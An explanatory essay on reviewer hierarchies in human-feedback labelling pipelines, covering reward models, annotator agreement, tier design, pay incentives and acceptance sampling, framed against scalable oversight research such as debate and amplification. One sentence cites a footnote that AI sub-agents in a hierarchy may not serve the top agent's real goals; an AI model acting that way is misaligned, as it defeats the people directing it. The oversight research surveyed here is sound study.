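# Reviewer hierarchies in human feedback pipelines as a form of scalable oversight

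## Human feedback and the problem of checking it

Companies that build AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude pay people to judge what the models write. Developers train on these judgements, called human feedback, so that the next version of a model writes more of what people approved and less of what they rejected. Annotators, who make the first judgements, often work for a data vendor rather than the developer, and someone has to check their work. In a large operation, reviewers do this, a higher tier judges a sample of the work again from scratch, and a few managers or researchers at the top settle any remaining disputes.

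A reviewer hierarchy of this kind is ordinary quality control. It also resembles several proposals from scalable oversight, the field of AI safety research on supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check unaided. How closely it resembles them depends on what the feedback consists of and how it goes wrong.

### What people supply

The basic unit of human feedback is the preference label, a person's record of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Nathan Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the online RLHF Book, that these labels are popular because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Reviewers often choose on a five-point or eight-point scale running from "A much better" to "B much better" (an even number of points rules out ties). Developers usually discard the strength of the preference before training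 and keep only the winner. Both answers may be wrong, in which case the label marks the less wrong one.

Annotators also write answers themselves, which a model learns to imitate early in its training. A critique, which is a written account of what is wrong with an answer, carries more information than a bare preference but takes far longer to write. The OpenAI paper *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that experienced contractors took a median of about fifty minutes to write one critique of a piece of code.

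By 2026, experts put a good deal of effort into scoring rubrics, which are sets of explicit criteria for judging an answer. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea back to educational measurement. In the most fine-grained rubrics, every criterion is a yes-or-no question. *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts with an average of 7.44 expert-curated criteria each. A language model marked the answers against these criteria, and the marks were turned into a training reward. The marking for the whole training run cost about $12. When a model can mark answers this cheaply, people contribute almost entirely by setting the criteria, and that is also where almost all the human error occurs. One badly worded criterion distorts the mark of every answer to that prompt. The AI judge can err too. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes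 a strong dependence on the judge's quality as a drawback of rubric rewards, although its subtitle calls post-training "robust to erroneous rewards".

### From labels to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard way to train on preferences. The RLHF Book describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Finally, they have the first model answer many prompts, score the answers with the reward model, and adjust the first model towards answers that score well. The reward model is used in this last step because no annotator could judge every answer.

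Most of this section uses one example, in which a user asks for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder "/safedir". Answer A checks whether the file's path begins with the characters "/safedir". This looks sensible, but it also allows a file in "/safedir_old". The prompt and this flaw come from McAleese and colleagues. Answer B, invented here for contrast, is longer but better, because it compares whole folder names and so rejects such files.

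The usual reward model converts the gap between two scores $r_B$ and $r_A$ into a probability that a person prefers B:

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_B-r_A)}}$$

Suppose the half-trained reward model gives B a score of 1.8 and A a score of 1.0. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the annotator prefers B is 0.69. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's label. If the annotator chose B, the penalty is 0.37, and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator overlooked the hole and chose the shorter answer, the penalty is 1.17, and training shrinks the gap. The strength of the push on the gap is one minus the probability given to the label, which is 0.31 for the correct label and 0.69 for the mistaken one. Because the reward model already favours the better answer, the mistaken label in this example pushes more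 than twice as hard as the correct one.

A single mistake has little effect among many other labels. But if annotators regularly prefer short code with a plausible-looking check, the reward model learns to score such code highly, and the language model learns to write it.

### Why one layer is not enough

Some of the work is hard even for experienced annotators. The contractors in the OpenAI paper came from the pool that labelled data for ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, but they still missed many of the bugs that other contractors had planted. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mostly to short reviews, then to gaps in knowledge of particular libraries, then to the difficulty of the bugs. The planted bugs were harder to spot than those that models produce by themselves, so the experiment overstates how much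 annotators miss in ordinary work. A second finding avoids this weakness because it comes from real ChatGPT training data. The paper's AI critics found hundreds of errors in data that a person had rated "flawless", and most of those tasks did not involve code.

A preference label also does not show how much effort went into it, since one that took ten seconds looks exactly like one that took ten minutes. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists lack of interest, fading attention and time pressure among the causes of simple mistakes. It adds that knowledge workers increasingly pass their work to chatbots, which defeats the purpose of asking a person. Asking people to grade their own work does not help much. When contractors at OpenAI rated critiques they had written, their ratings were typically higher than those of independent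 raters.

Some questions have no agreed answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, even though they had passed a screening test, received detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found about the same rate when annotators compared two summaries, where chance agreement would be 50%. The researchers on that project agreed with one another only about 73% of the time too. This is a problem for a reviewer hierarchy, because when one researcher overrules an annotator on a comparison like this, a second researcher might well have sided with the annotator.

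An agreement rate alone doesn't show whether annotators disagree because of mistakes or differences in taste. Suppose every pair had one right answer and annotators erred independently and equally often. Agreement of 73% would then mean that each annotator was right about 84% of the time. Annotators who made no mistakes, but whose tastes split 84 to 16 on every pair, would also agree 73% of the time. Checking would improve the labels in the first case, but in the second it would only replace some annotators' taste with the reviewer's.

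Part of the disagreement comes from unclear instructions. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images, had three annotators judge each item and revised the instructions over several pilot rounds. Unanimous verdicts on whether an answer was correct rose from 61% to 75%. Annotators can also misunderstand what the client expects. In an early OpenAI project, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers chose the same answer as the annotators at their vendor, Scale AI, 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, compared with 25% for guessing. The low agreement complicated the vendor's quality control, since a vendor cannot easily tell a careless annotator from a careful one who has misunderstood the client's wishes.

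There is some evidence against checking every label. The summarisation team found that filtering its data generally made the reward model worse. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still better than nothing, and leaving out workers with poor agreement rates did not help. These results concern discarding labels rather than correcting them, but they suggest that scattered errors do fairly little harm in a large dataset. Size does not protect against errors that many annotators share, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* warns that annotators' mistakes can be correlated. A second layer of review is probably worthwhile mainly for catching these shared errors, provided the reviewers do not make them too.

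### One item on its way up

In a simple hierarchy, the annotator reads both answers in the file-opening pair, tries A on an ordinary file, sees that it works, and labels A as better because it is shorter and clearer. A reviewer can then approve, correct or reject the label. The reviewer sees the annotator's choice along with the two answers, runs A once more, and approves. If the reviewer had been unsure, the rules might have allowed escalation, which means passing the item to a higher tier.

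The item now counts as finished, but it is selected for the spot check, in which a higher tier judges a sample of finished work again. The researcher who gets it knows this kind of security hole, tries a path in "/safedir_old", and labels B as better. The two labels now conflict, and the operation needs a procedure for turning them into one, which is called adjudication. It is quick in this case because the researcher belongs to the top tier, whose judgement the operation treats as correct, so B stands. The researcher also adds a rule to the instructions that a security flaw outweighs brevity.

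If the sample had missed the item, the label "A is better" would have gone into the reward model with two people's approval. Most errors that get past the reviewer do reach the reward model. Suppose a batch holds 10,000 pairs, annotators mislabel 1,600, and reviewers catch half of those. If the top tier then spot-checks 5% of the batch and makes no mistakes, it will find and correct about 40 of the remaining 800 errors, and 760 will reach the reward model. The sample corrects few errors directly, so it is valuable mainly for what managers learn from it about the rest of the batch and for the new line in the instructions.

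Reviewers in every tier also have to work quickly, because labels help most when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one. A label that arrives late may concern a model the developer has already replaced. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract as worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks and a buyer who expects to discard more of the early batches while the two sides work out what they want.

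### Too much work, and work that is too hard

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let limited or weaker supervisors reliably judge more work, or harder work, than they could unaided. The definition covers two problems, the amount of work and its difficulty, which researchers have not always distinguished.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) popularised the term "scalable oversight" and presented it as a problem of limited human attention. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The owner could judge the result well by inspecting it for a few hours, but cannot do so for every training run, so the robot's training has to rely on signs that are easy to check, such as visible dirt on the floor. The paper proposed combining occasional use of the slow, true judgement with frequent use of a quick, imperfect one. A reviewer hierarchy does much the same with people, using the researcher's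 careful verdict as the slow judgement and the annotator's label as the quick one. The paper also lists a hierarchy of AI agents among its remedies. A top-level agent delegates to sub-agents and rewards them for completing their part. The paper notes in a footnote that the sub-agents may not serve the top agent's real goals, a concern familiar to people who manage vendors.

Later definitions focus more on how difficult the work is to evaluate. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) similarly refers to tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly. Surveys still include both this difficulty and the limits on how much people can review. *AI Alignment*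 (2023) lists the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people must evaluate. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists agents that work faster than a person can review and agents that work outside the reviewer's expertise.

A rough test for distinguishing the two problems is whether the errors would disappear if the people in the top tier had unlimited time and looked at every item themselves. If so, the problem was volume; otherwise, it was difficulty. The file-opening pair was a volume problem, because the researcher saw the flaw at once and only had to come across the item. But at fifty minutes per item, one person working forty hours a week can review 48 items, so a weekly batch of 5,000 would need more than a hundred such people.

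Some questions are difficult for human reviewers to judge, such as whether an experiment is good evidence that an AI model will behave honestly after release. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, classes such questions among tasks that have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. More hours from the same researchers would help a little, but adding a third tier of reviewers who share their blind spots would not.

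A reviewer hierarchy mainly helps with the volume of work to be checked. A few trusted people can apply their judgement to far more work than they could read by writing instructions, checking samples and making corrections. The hierarchy helps with work that is difficult to judge only when somebody in the organisation already has the missing knowledge and the item reaches that person.

Researchers disagree about whether the volume of work or its difficulty will be the first problem for human oversight. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, compare the 2016 and 2022 definitions and expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI output exceeds what experts can understand. Their evidence comes from software. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and human review comments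 per line have fallen in leading open-source AI projects. They also know of no research on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output, which makes data-labelling practices more interesting. Bowkis and colleagues, by contrast, see difficulty as already pervasive in safety research. The two papers look at different kinds of work, and each may well be right about its own.

### Four proposals for harder work

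*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling. People train a simple assistant with a reward model, use it to help them judge a more capable model while they train that one, and repeat. The paper compares this to a company in which each manager only has to evaluate their direct reports, and leaves open whether errors accumulate from one level to the next.

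*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer before a human judge and each is trained to win. The method relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, the judge only needs to decide the last narrow point in dispute, such as whether "/safedir_old" gets past the check.

In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of a model, and combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the person repeats the process with copies of the improved model. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) reports experiments on five toy problems with a hand-written program in place of the person, so it did not test whether people can split up real questions.

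With AI-written critiques, a model points out flaws in an answer and a person decides which objections are valid. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) introduced the method when models could mostly help annotators search more carefully. The OpenAI bug-finding work applied it to data from a commercial pipeline. Of the four proposals, AI-written critiques come closest to giving an ordinary reviewer a better tool.

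Bowkis and colleagues point out that the first three protocols, as originally stated, assume that one person can judge each small piece clearly and correctly. A reviewer hierarchy assumes the same of its top tier. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company running such a protocol in production.

### What outsiders can see

Companies use reviewer hierarchies in production but publish little about them. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the whole process. As of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how it was collected. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent human preference datasets available. Vendors' standard contracts often forbid buyers to release the data. In the 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert says that companies normally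 keep their instructions to annotators private. OpenAI published its InstructGPT instructions in 2022, but the document later disappeared from its original location. Outsiders do not know the mix of human and AI labels behind current models, and they cannot trace whether a finished model reflects what its annotators were told to reward.

The remaining evidence is uneven. Papers that describe a dataset or a training method are the best source of numbers, and most of the figures above come from them. But they tend to describe research projects in which the researchers wrote the instructions and answered annotators' questions themselves, which is closer supervision than a vendor with thousands of workers is likely to provide. Companies' own statements cover the large operations, but vendors write them to win customers, and Lambert reports that some vendors have listed clients they never worked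 with. Workers' accounts, mostly published in the press, are often the only evidence of how the rules operate day to day, such as how much time a task really gets or what happens to someone who disputes a rejection. But each worker sees only one tier of one project, and people with a grievance have more reason to talk to a reporter.

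## Dividing the work into tiers

The designer of a reviewer hierarchy must decide how many tiers it will have, whether reviewers may correct work or only accept or reject it, how much of the work they see, and how to choose and pay them. Vendors seldom publish these decisions, but one academic project has published nearly all of them, including its pay scale. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li et al., 2026) describes how a team based mostly at Carnegie Mellon University captioned about 4,000 video clips, and presents the method as a form of scalable oversight.

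The clips average about six seconds, and each needs five captions, covering the subjects, the scene, the motion, the spatial layout and the camera work. A model writes the first draft, using labels such as "camera shake" that people have already attached to the clip. An annotator watches the clip and critiques the draft, and the model rewrites the caption to follow the critique. If the result is still wrong, the annotator revises the critique and tries again. A reviewer then checks both the critique and the caption. The managers, who also wrote the paper, check a random sample of the reviewers' work and decide appeals.

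All this took about fifteen minutes a clip. In a pilot, untrained crowd workers spent the same time writing captions from scratch and produced about 110 words per clip, compared with 405 here. The model writes more fluently than the annotators but perceives the video less accurately, often confusing left and right. The researchers could settle most disputes by rewatching six seconds of video, so the hierarchy deals mainly with the volume of work.

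### How many tiers

The three human tiers in the video project are about 20 annotators, 8 reviewers, and the authors, who act as managers. A separate group of 30 film-makers, designers and game artists meets the authors every week to define terms and settle ambiguous cases.

A further tier is worth paying for only if it catches errors that the tiers below missed, and each added tier catches far fewer. In the earlier example of 10,000 preference labels, annotators made 1,600 mistakes and reviewers caught 800 of them. If a second set of equally good reviewers reread the whole batch, they would catch about 400 more for the same money, and probably fewer, because the first set has already removed the obvious errors. It usually makes more sense for an upper tier to read a sample to assess the people below.

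*Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025), a paper on labelling personal information in text, describes three layers that work partly in this way. A quality assurance team monitored the annotators, and quality managers then monitored the work. The reviews gave annotators a quality score and showed which common errors they needed retraining on.

Small groups can manage with less structure. Five experts built the dataset in *Finch* (2025), a test of how well AI models handle finance and accounting work in spreadsheets. One was a full-time reviewer, and the other four created tasks and reviewed each other's. The full-time reviewer and one other person typically checked each task.

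Work can also be divided by subject. In the project behind *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, every prompt on a controversial, toxic or adversarial topic went to annotators with extra training in ethics and safety. Escalation often depends on an ordinary annotator noticing that an item is beyond them. Sorting by subject avoids this, as long as somebody sorts the prompts correctly.

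### Approve, correct or reject

Rejecting a preference label is the same as correcting it, because only one other label is possible. The choice between the two matters for critiques and written answers, where someone still has to write a better version after a reviewer rejects the work.

In the video pipeline, a reviewer can approve or reject a caption, and a reviewer who rejects one redoes it with the tools the annotator used. This produces a usable caption quickly, and the annotator can see what changed. But the reviewer's version becomes final, so any mistake the reviewer introduces will probably stay unless a manager happens to check that caption or the annotator appeals.

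The *Finch* team revised about 40% of its tasks at least once and put more than 20 through three or more rounds of checking. The project took over 700 hours of expert time. Discussing revisions keeps the person who knows the task best involved and probably teaches them something, but it would be hard to fit into a commercial contract with weekly deliveries.

A third possibility is to give the rejected task to someone else. In *CrossNews-UA* (2025), a dataset of news articles compared across four languages, rejected tasks went to annotators with strong records. This suits short tasks, where starting again takes little work. Workers appealed fewer than 10% of rejections, which the paper takes as a sign that its quality control was effective. It might also mean that most tasks were too small to be worth the effort of an appeal.

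Reviewers cannot correct some kinds of work. *Fine-grained Activities of People Worldwide* (Byrne, Castañón and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of 1.45 million clips from videos that people in 33 countries filmed with a phone app. Reviewers could not film the scenes again, so they rated each video, and the ratings decided whether the person who filmed it was paid.

All three actions start from what is already on the reviewer's screen, so omissions are easy to miss. In the annotation tool from *AISPA* (2026), a project that audits the standing instructions developers give to chatbots, a model marks passages of interest, and a person accepts, rejects or modifies each one and can attach a note explaining why. To catch omissions, the person can also select text that the model overlooked. A reviewer of human work needs the same option, particularly for critiques, where the most serious fault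 may be a problem the annotator never mentioned.

It also helps to require reviewers to supply the right answer. Cen and colleagues examined an earlier OpenAI dataset of critiques and found that nearly half pointed out a fault without giving enough information to fix it. In MM-RLHF, a dataset that includes questions about videos, the share was about 90%. One critique of an answer about a cricketer's age reads, in full, "The answer is incorrect." In the video pipeline, a critique like that would fail immediately, because the model could not use it to write a better caption. Similarly, it is much harder for reviewers to reject work carelessly when they have to redo it themselves.

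### All of the work or part of it

The eight reviewers in the video project check every critique and every caption. All eight were promoted from among the annotators, which leaves many fewer people to write captions if reviewers stop captioning once promoted. In that case, there are two reviewers for every three remaining annotators. In return, the project gets an accuracy figure for each annotator on each batch, which it uses to set pay. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025), which describes a companion dataset for the Polish models, reports that a senior annotator also reviewed all the instructions written by more than 50 annotators.

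Full review gets expensive as an operation grows. Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). At the video project's ratio, 12,000 of those contractors would be reviewers.

*CrossNews-UA* automated most of its checking. Three annotators judged each pair of articles, and a majority vote settled the multiple-choice questions. A language model checked their written explanations and whether they had followed the guidelines. Staff reviewed an item only if all three annotators gave different answers or someone appealed a rejection. This makes review cheap, but staff mostly see items where people visibly disagree. If two annotators misread an article in the same way, their answer wins the vote, and no reviewer sees it unless the language model flags a problem.

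### Choosing reviewers

More than 600 people applied to the video project, most of them with experience in film-making, motion design or recording video games. They took several rounds of multiple-choice exams on terms such as "dolly zoom", and the project removed anyone who could not reach 90% after three attempts. The paper gives the number who got through as about 100 in one place and 50 in another, with about 30 scoring above 90%. Those who remained began by labeling clips. After labeling more than 300 clips with a strong record, about 20 moved up to captioning, starting with practice on 100 captions that the authors had written and checked. About 8 of those 20 later became reviewers.

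This selection was expensive because each new annotator needed six weeks to three months of paid training. Cen and colleagues call this training their largest single cost and the main reason they stopped at about 4,000 clips. By comparison, captioning and reviewing those clips would have cost about $20,000 at the project's standard rates.

To become a reviewer, an annotator must score 80–90% accuracy on three consecutive sets of ten clips and finish at least one set a day, though a diagram in the same paper gives the requirement as about 100 clips. A new reviewer may therefore have recently had 10–20% of their own captions corrected. That standard may be high enough for such detailed captions, but promotion alone is not enough reason to assume that a reviewer's corrections are right.

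The existing reviewers also determine each annotator's accuracy score, so the project promotes annotators who agree with them. Suppose the reviewers all call a high camera angle a "bird's-eye view", a term the project's guidelines reserve for a view straight down. An annotator who follows the guidelines will get a lower score, less money and less chance of promotion, which makes someone who could correct the reviewers unlikely to become one. Appeals and spot checks can correct this, but only if the managers know the correct usage themselves.

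Writing good captions and noticing faults in someone else's are different skills, so promoting people for their captions relies on only indirect evidence that they can review well. Byrne and colleagues also promoted reviewers from people who had submitted good videos, but kept testing them as reviewers. They mixed gold items into the daily queue, which were videos they had deliberately corrupted or an administrator had already judged, and gave reviewers feedback on the results.

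Other projects use qualifications, such as the Polish instruction corpus, whose senior annotators all had PhDs. A doctorate is quick to verify and may well indicate knowledge of the subject, but it is weak evidence that someone will apply long guidelines consistently. The main *PLLuM* project tested this directly for its ordinary annotators, who had to agree with expert labels often enough before starting live work.

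### What each side earns

In the video project, a set consists of ten clips with 50 captions. The paper appears to count each of the five caption types as a task, so each task in a set has ten captions. An annotator earns $30 for a set, plus $5 if accuracy is at least 90% on every task. The project deducts $5, $10 or $15 if any task falls to 70%, 50% or 30%. A reviewer earns $15 for checking a set with no task below 90%, and more if the annotator did worse.

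| Annotator's weakest task | Annotator earns | Reviewer earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or above | $35 | $15 | $50 |
| Between 70% and 90% | $30 | $20 | $50 |
| 70% or below | $25 | $25 | $50 |
| 50% or below | $20 | $30 | $50 |
| 30% or below | $15 | $35 | $50 |

On a good set, the annotator earns $35 and the reviewer $15. On the worst sets, the amounts are reversed. At fifteen minutes a clip, a set takes two and a half hours, so an annotator earns about $14 an hour for good work and $6 for the worst. The project always pays $50 a set, so each dollar the annotator loses goes to the reviewer.

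Paying reviewers more for bad sets makes sense because those sets have more captions to redo. With a flat fee of $15, reviewers would earn the least per hour on the worst sets, and a reviewer in a hurry would be tempted to approve them. The higher rate encourages reviewers to look carefully.

It also pays reviewers for unnecessary corrections. Suppose a reviewer has corrected two of the ten spatial captions and nothing else. Spatial accuracy is 80%, and the reviewer earns $20. Correcting a third spatial caption would move $5 from the annotator to the reviewer, even if the reviewer could honestly have accepted the caption. For example, it might say that a diver stands in the middle ground, where another careful viewer would say the foreground.

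Because pay depends on the weakest task, the number of errors matters less than how they are spread across caption types. Five errors, one in each type, leave every task at 90%, and the annotator still earns the full $35. Three errors in the same type reduce the annotator's pay to $25. Once the reviewer has found two spatial errors, finding the first error in each of the other four types earns the reviewer nothing extra. The reviewer therefore has a financial reason to look harder at the caption types where they have already found errors. These are often the spatial captions, because the model's drafts are weakest there.

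The project restrains reviewers in two ways. Annotators can see each correction and ask for a regrade by emailing the reviewer and a manager. Managers spot-check sets at random, and a reviewer whose work has major problems has to redo the whole set. After three such incidents, the project suspends the reviewer. These rules probably deter reckless reviewing, but they are less likely to catch a reviewer who makes one doubtful correction per set, because one debatable caption in fifty would hardly count as a major problem. An annotator could appeal to recover the $5, but the appeal would take time and might lose them some goodwill.

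Byrne and colleagues paid reviewers a fixed fee for each review, whatever the verdict. Usually three reviewers rated a video, and its maker got paid if the average rating passed a threshold. No reviewer gained by being harsh, and the other two ratings diluted any one reviewer's mistake. But a fixed fee rewards fast, careless work, which is why the gold items were needed. Neither team compared its pay scheme with the other's, so the choice between them rests more on reasoning about incentives than on evidence.

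### Whether the second check improved the model

Cen and colleagues tested whether the reviewers' work was useful for training. They compared a model trained on the annotators' original critiques with one trained on critiques that had passed the second check.

| | Before the second check | After the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Caption score | 14.8 | 18.2 |
| Reward accuracy | 73.1% | 89.8% |
| Critique score | 35.7 | 41.7 |

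The caption and critique scores use BLEU-4, which measures how closely the words and short phrases in a text match those in a reference. Reward accuracy is the share of cases in which the trained model scores the finished caption above the first draft, where guessing would give 50%.

Other results from the same experiment make these large gains more believable. The team deliberately damaged the checked critiques, and models trained on the damaged versions did worse than the model trained on the annotators' unchecked critiques. Inserting or substituting false details lowered reward accuracy to 47.1%, and removing necessary corrections lowered it to 56.6%. Errors in critiques affect training, so a tier that removes them should help.

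The size of the gain is less certain, because the test material came from the same pipeline. The project produced about 20,000 sets of draft, critique and finished caption, and reserved 5,000 of them as the benchmark. The paper states that the project used the final version, after the second check, for both training and evaluation, so the reference captions had already passed the same reviewers. A model trained on checked critiques has had more opportunity to learn how those reviewers describe a scene, and using their words raises its BLEU-4 score. The reward test has a similar problem, because it counts the pipeline's finished caption as the right answer. If the reviewers share a mistaken habit, a model that learns it will score better.

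Some of the finished captions contain mistakes, or at least ambiguities. One published example places a bearded man "on the far left" of a group and then another man "to his left". This makes sense only if "to his left" means the bearded man's own left, and the project trains annotators to distinguish a person's left from the left of the frame. The finished captions still average 5.0 out of 5 on every aspect in the team's own ratings. But a five means that no changes are needed, which is roughly the condition for a reviewer to approve a caption, so the perfect average adds little independent evidence of quality.

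Cen and colleagues also report that 95% of captions were accurate after one round of critique and rewriting, and that only the other 5% needed a second reviewer pass. If reviewers changed so little, it is surprising that their changes raised reward accuracy by almost 17 percentage points, especially since the OpenAI summarisation project found that its less reliable labels were still worth keeping. A few bad critiques may do far more damage than a few bad preference labels, but it seems more likely that the reviewers changed considerably more than 5% of the work, which would also fit a promotion standard of 80–90% accuracy.

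The best additional test would be for outside experts to compare captions from the two models without knowing which model wrote which caption. The project did run one test beyond its own benchmark. A video generator followed detailed instructions better when trained on captions from the project's model than when trained on captions the same model wrote before its own training. But this test measures the value of the entire pipeline, from the exams to the final check, and cannot isolate the reviewers' contribution.

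On a typical set, the annotator earned $30 and the reviewer $20, so dropping the review would have paid for two-thirds more captions. The eight reviewers were also among the best captioners and could have been writing captions themselves. The second check probably improved the model, but it is unclear whether it was the best use of the reviewers' time, because the experiment compared checked critiques with unchecked ones and did not include a larger unchecked dataset.

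### Tiers at commercial data companies

Commercial operations use similar tiers, but reporting on them gives few details. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), the Chinese version of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, follows a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined a Mercor project. Several hundred people on the project were writing sample prompts, ideal answers and criteria for judging answers. Each task took hours, and the results then went to other workers for further review. Managers called the customer only "the client" and did not explain what the project was for. This secrecy makes it harder for annotators to do good work, because what counts as a good answer depends largely on what the client wants.

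The project paused two days after Katya started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. In an essay excerpted by Longreads (2026), a screenwriter named Fowler describes a similar experience of being hired and dismissed on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. The video project spent months training each annotator and then promoted people based on their records. That system cannot work if projects end within days, unless the platform carries a worker's record from one project to the next.

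Fowler also describes waiting in line on a 24-hour Zoom call to discuss a task with a reviewer. Talking can clear up a misunderstanding before the annotator repeats it many times, which a correction without discussion may not do. *I Work in Hollywood*, a repost of what appears to be the same essay, describes a project where a 22-year-old recent graduate who had hoped to go into investment banking was in charge of about ten "team leaders" and "data managers". The workers included experienced television writers, so the people above them did not necessarily know more about the subject. Their authority came from knowing the project's rules and, presumably, what the client wanted.

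Some companies also recruit senior staff directly. One advertisement on AITraining.jobs, *Swedish Team Lead at SuperAnnotate (SME), up to $60/hr*, is for an hourly contractor to lead quality assurance at the data company SuperAnnotate. Hiring from outside is faster than promotion and may bring in someone who does not share the existing reviewers' habits, but it leaves fewer openings for annotators. The Communications Workers of America's report on data workers in the United States, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, includes the headings "Dead-end jobs" and "unclear evaluation metrics".

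Training and discipline also differ sharply from those in the academic project. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on interviews with more than 50 contractors for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, and its competitors. One British worker spent 12 of 48 hours on unpaid training. A worker in India who compared pairs of AI answers had earned $20 to $30 when Outlier suspended their account for an unspecified policy breach. The worker asked for an explanation, got no proper response and was never paid.

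## Spot checks and gold items: how much a sample can show

Managers who cannot review every item can estimate quality by spot-checking a random sample, or by counting how many gold items an annotator gets right. Gold items are ones whose answers the managers already know. Spot checks measure the work that will go into training, but a trusted person has to review each sampled item. With a gold item, the trusted person only has to work out the answer once, because hundreds of annotators can be tested on the same item. However, managers then have to assume that annotators work as carefully on ordinary items as on gold ones.

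### Accepting or rejecting a batch

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes a complete rule for spot checks. Annotators compared pairs of AI answers, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately. A local data company recruited about 200 candidates, and the project kept 70 who matched the researchers' answer keys at least 90% of the time. The company's quality control team reviewed each finished batch. The researchers then sampled at least 10% of the batch and accepted it if they agreed with at least 90% of the sampled labels. At least two researchers had to approve a rejection.

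Suppose a batch has 500 labels and the researchers sample 50. The batch passes if they agree with at least 45, which leaves room for five disagreements. If they would disagree with a share $p$ of all the labels, the chance of passing is roughly

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \binom{50}{k} p^k (1-p)^{50-k}$$

| True agreement in the batch | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 80% | 5% |
| 85% | 22% |
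| 90% | 62% |
| 95% | 96% |

The formula is binomial, so it treats the batch as infinitely large. When 50 labels are drawn from a batch of exactly 500, a batch that is 85% correct passes 21% of the time, and one that is 95% correct fails 3% of the time instead of 4%, so the approximation makes little difference here.

The rule reliably stops very bad batches and seldom rejects good ones, but it is less reliable for batches in between. A batch with 85% agreement contains 75 labels that the researchers would dispute, and more than one such batch in five passes. Sampling 100 labels with the same 90% requirement would reduce that pass rate to about 10%, and a batch with 95% agreement would fail only about 1% of the time.

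Fixing the sample as a percentage is also a little odd, because precision depends mostly on the number of items checked. In a batch of 100, the researchers might check only ten labels, and a batch with 85% of its labels correct would pass 54% of the time. In a batch of 5,000 with the same accuracy, they would check 500, and the batch would pass less than one time in a thousand. A contractor whose labels were 85% correct could therefore improve its chance of passing by delivering small batches.

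Dai and colleagues chose 90% because they considered perfect agreement unachievable and too expensive, and because insisting on it might introduce the researchers' own biases into the data. Even 90% would be too high for some tasks. The OpenAI researchers who compared summaries agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A batch of 500 from an annotator who agreed with them equally often would pass this rule less than 1% of the time.

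### Choosing the sample size

Manufacturers and armies have long used such rules under the name acceptance sampling. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to labels. The manager picks one error rate low enough to accept and another high enough to reject. The manager then decides how much risk to tolerate of rejecting a good batch (the producer's risk) and of accepting a bad one (the consumer's risk). These four numbers determine how many items to check and how many errors to allow.

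If 95% agreement counts as good and 85% as bad, the Safe RLHF rule has a producer's risk of 4% and a consumer's risk of 22%. Klie and colleagues consider a much stricter case, in which a batch of 1,000 items is good at 1% errors and bad at 3%. To keep the producer's risk to 1% and the consumer's risk to 10%, they would check 428 of the 1,000 items and reject the batch if more than eight were wrong.

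Checking in stages saves some of this work. In a two-stage version of the same plan, the checker first reads 298 items, accepts the batch if at most four are wrong and rejects it if more than eleven are. The checker reads a second sample of 298 only if five to eleven are wrong. The checker can also decide after each item whether to stop, which takes about half as many items as estimating the error rate with similar guarantees. But the manager then learns only whether the batch passed, not its error rate.

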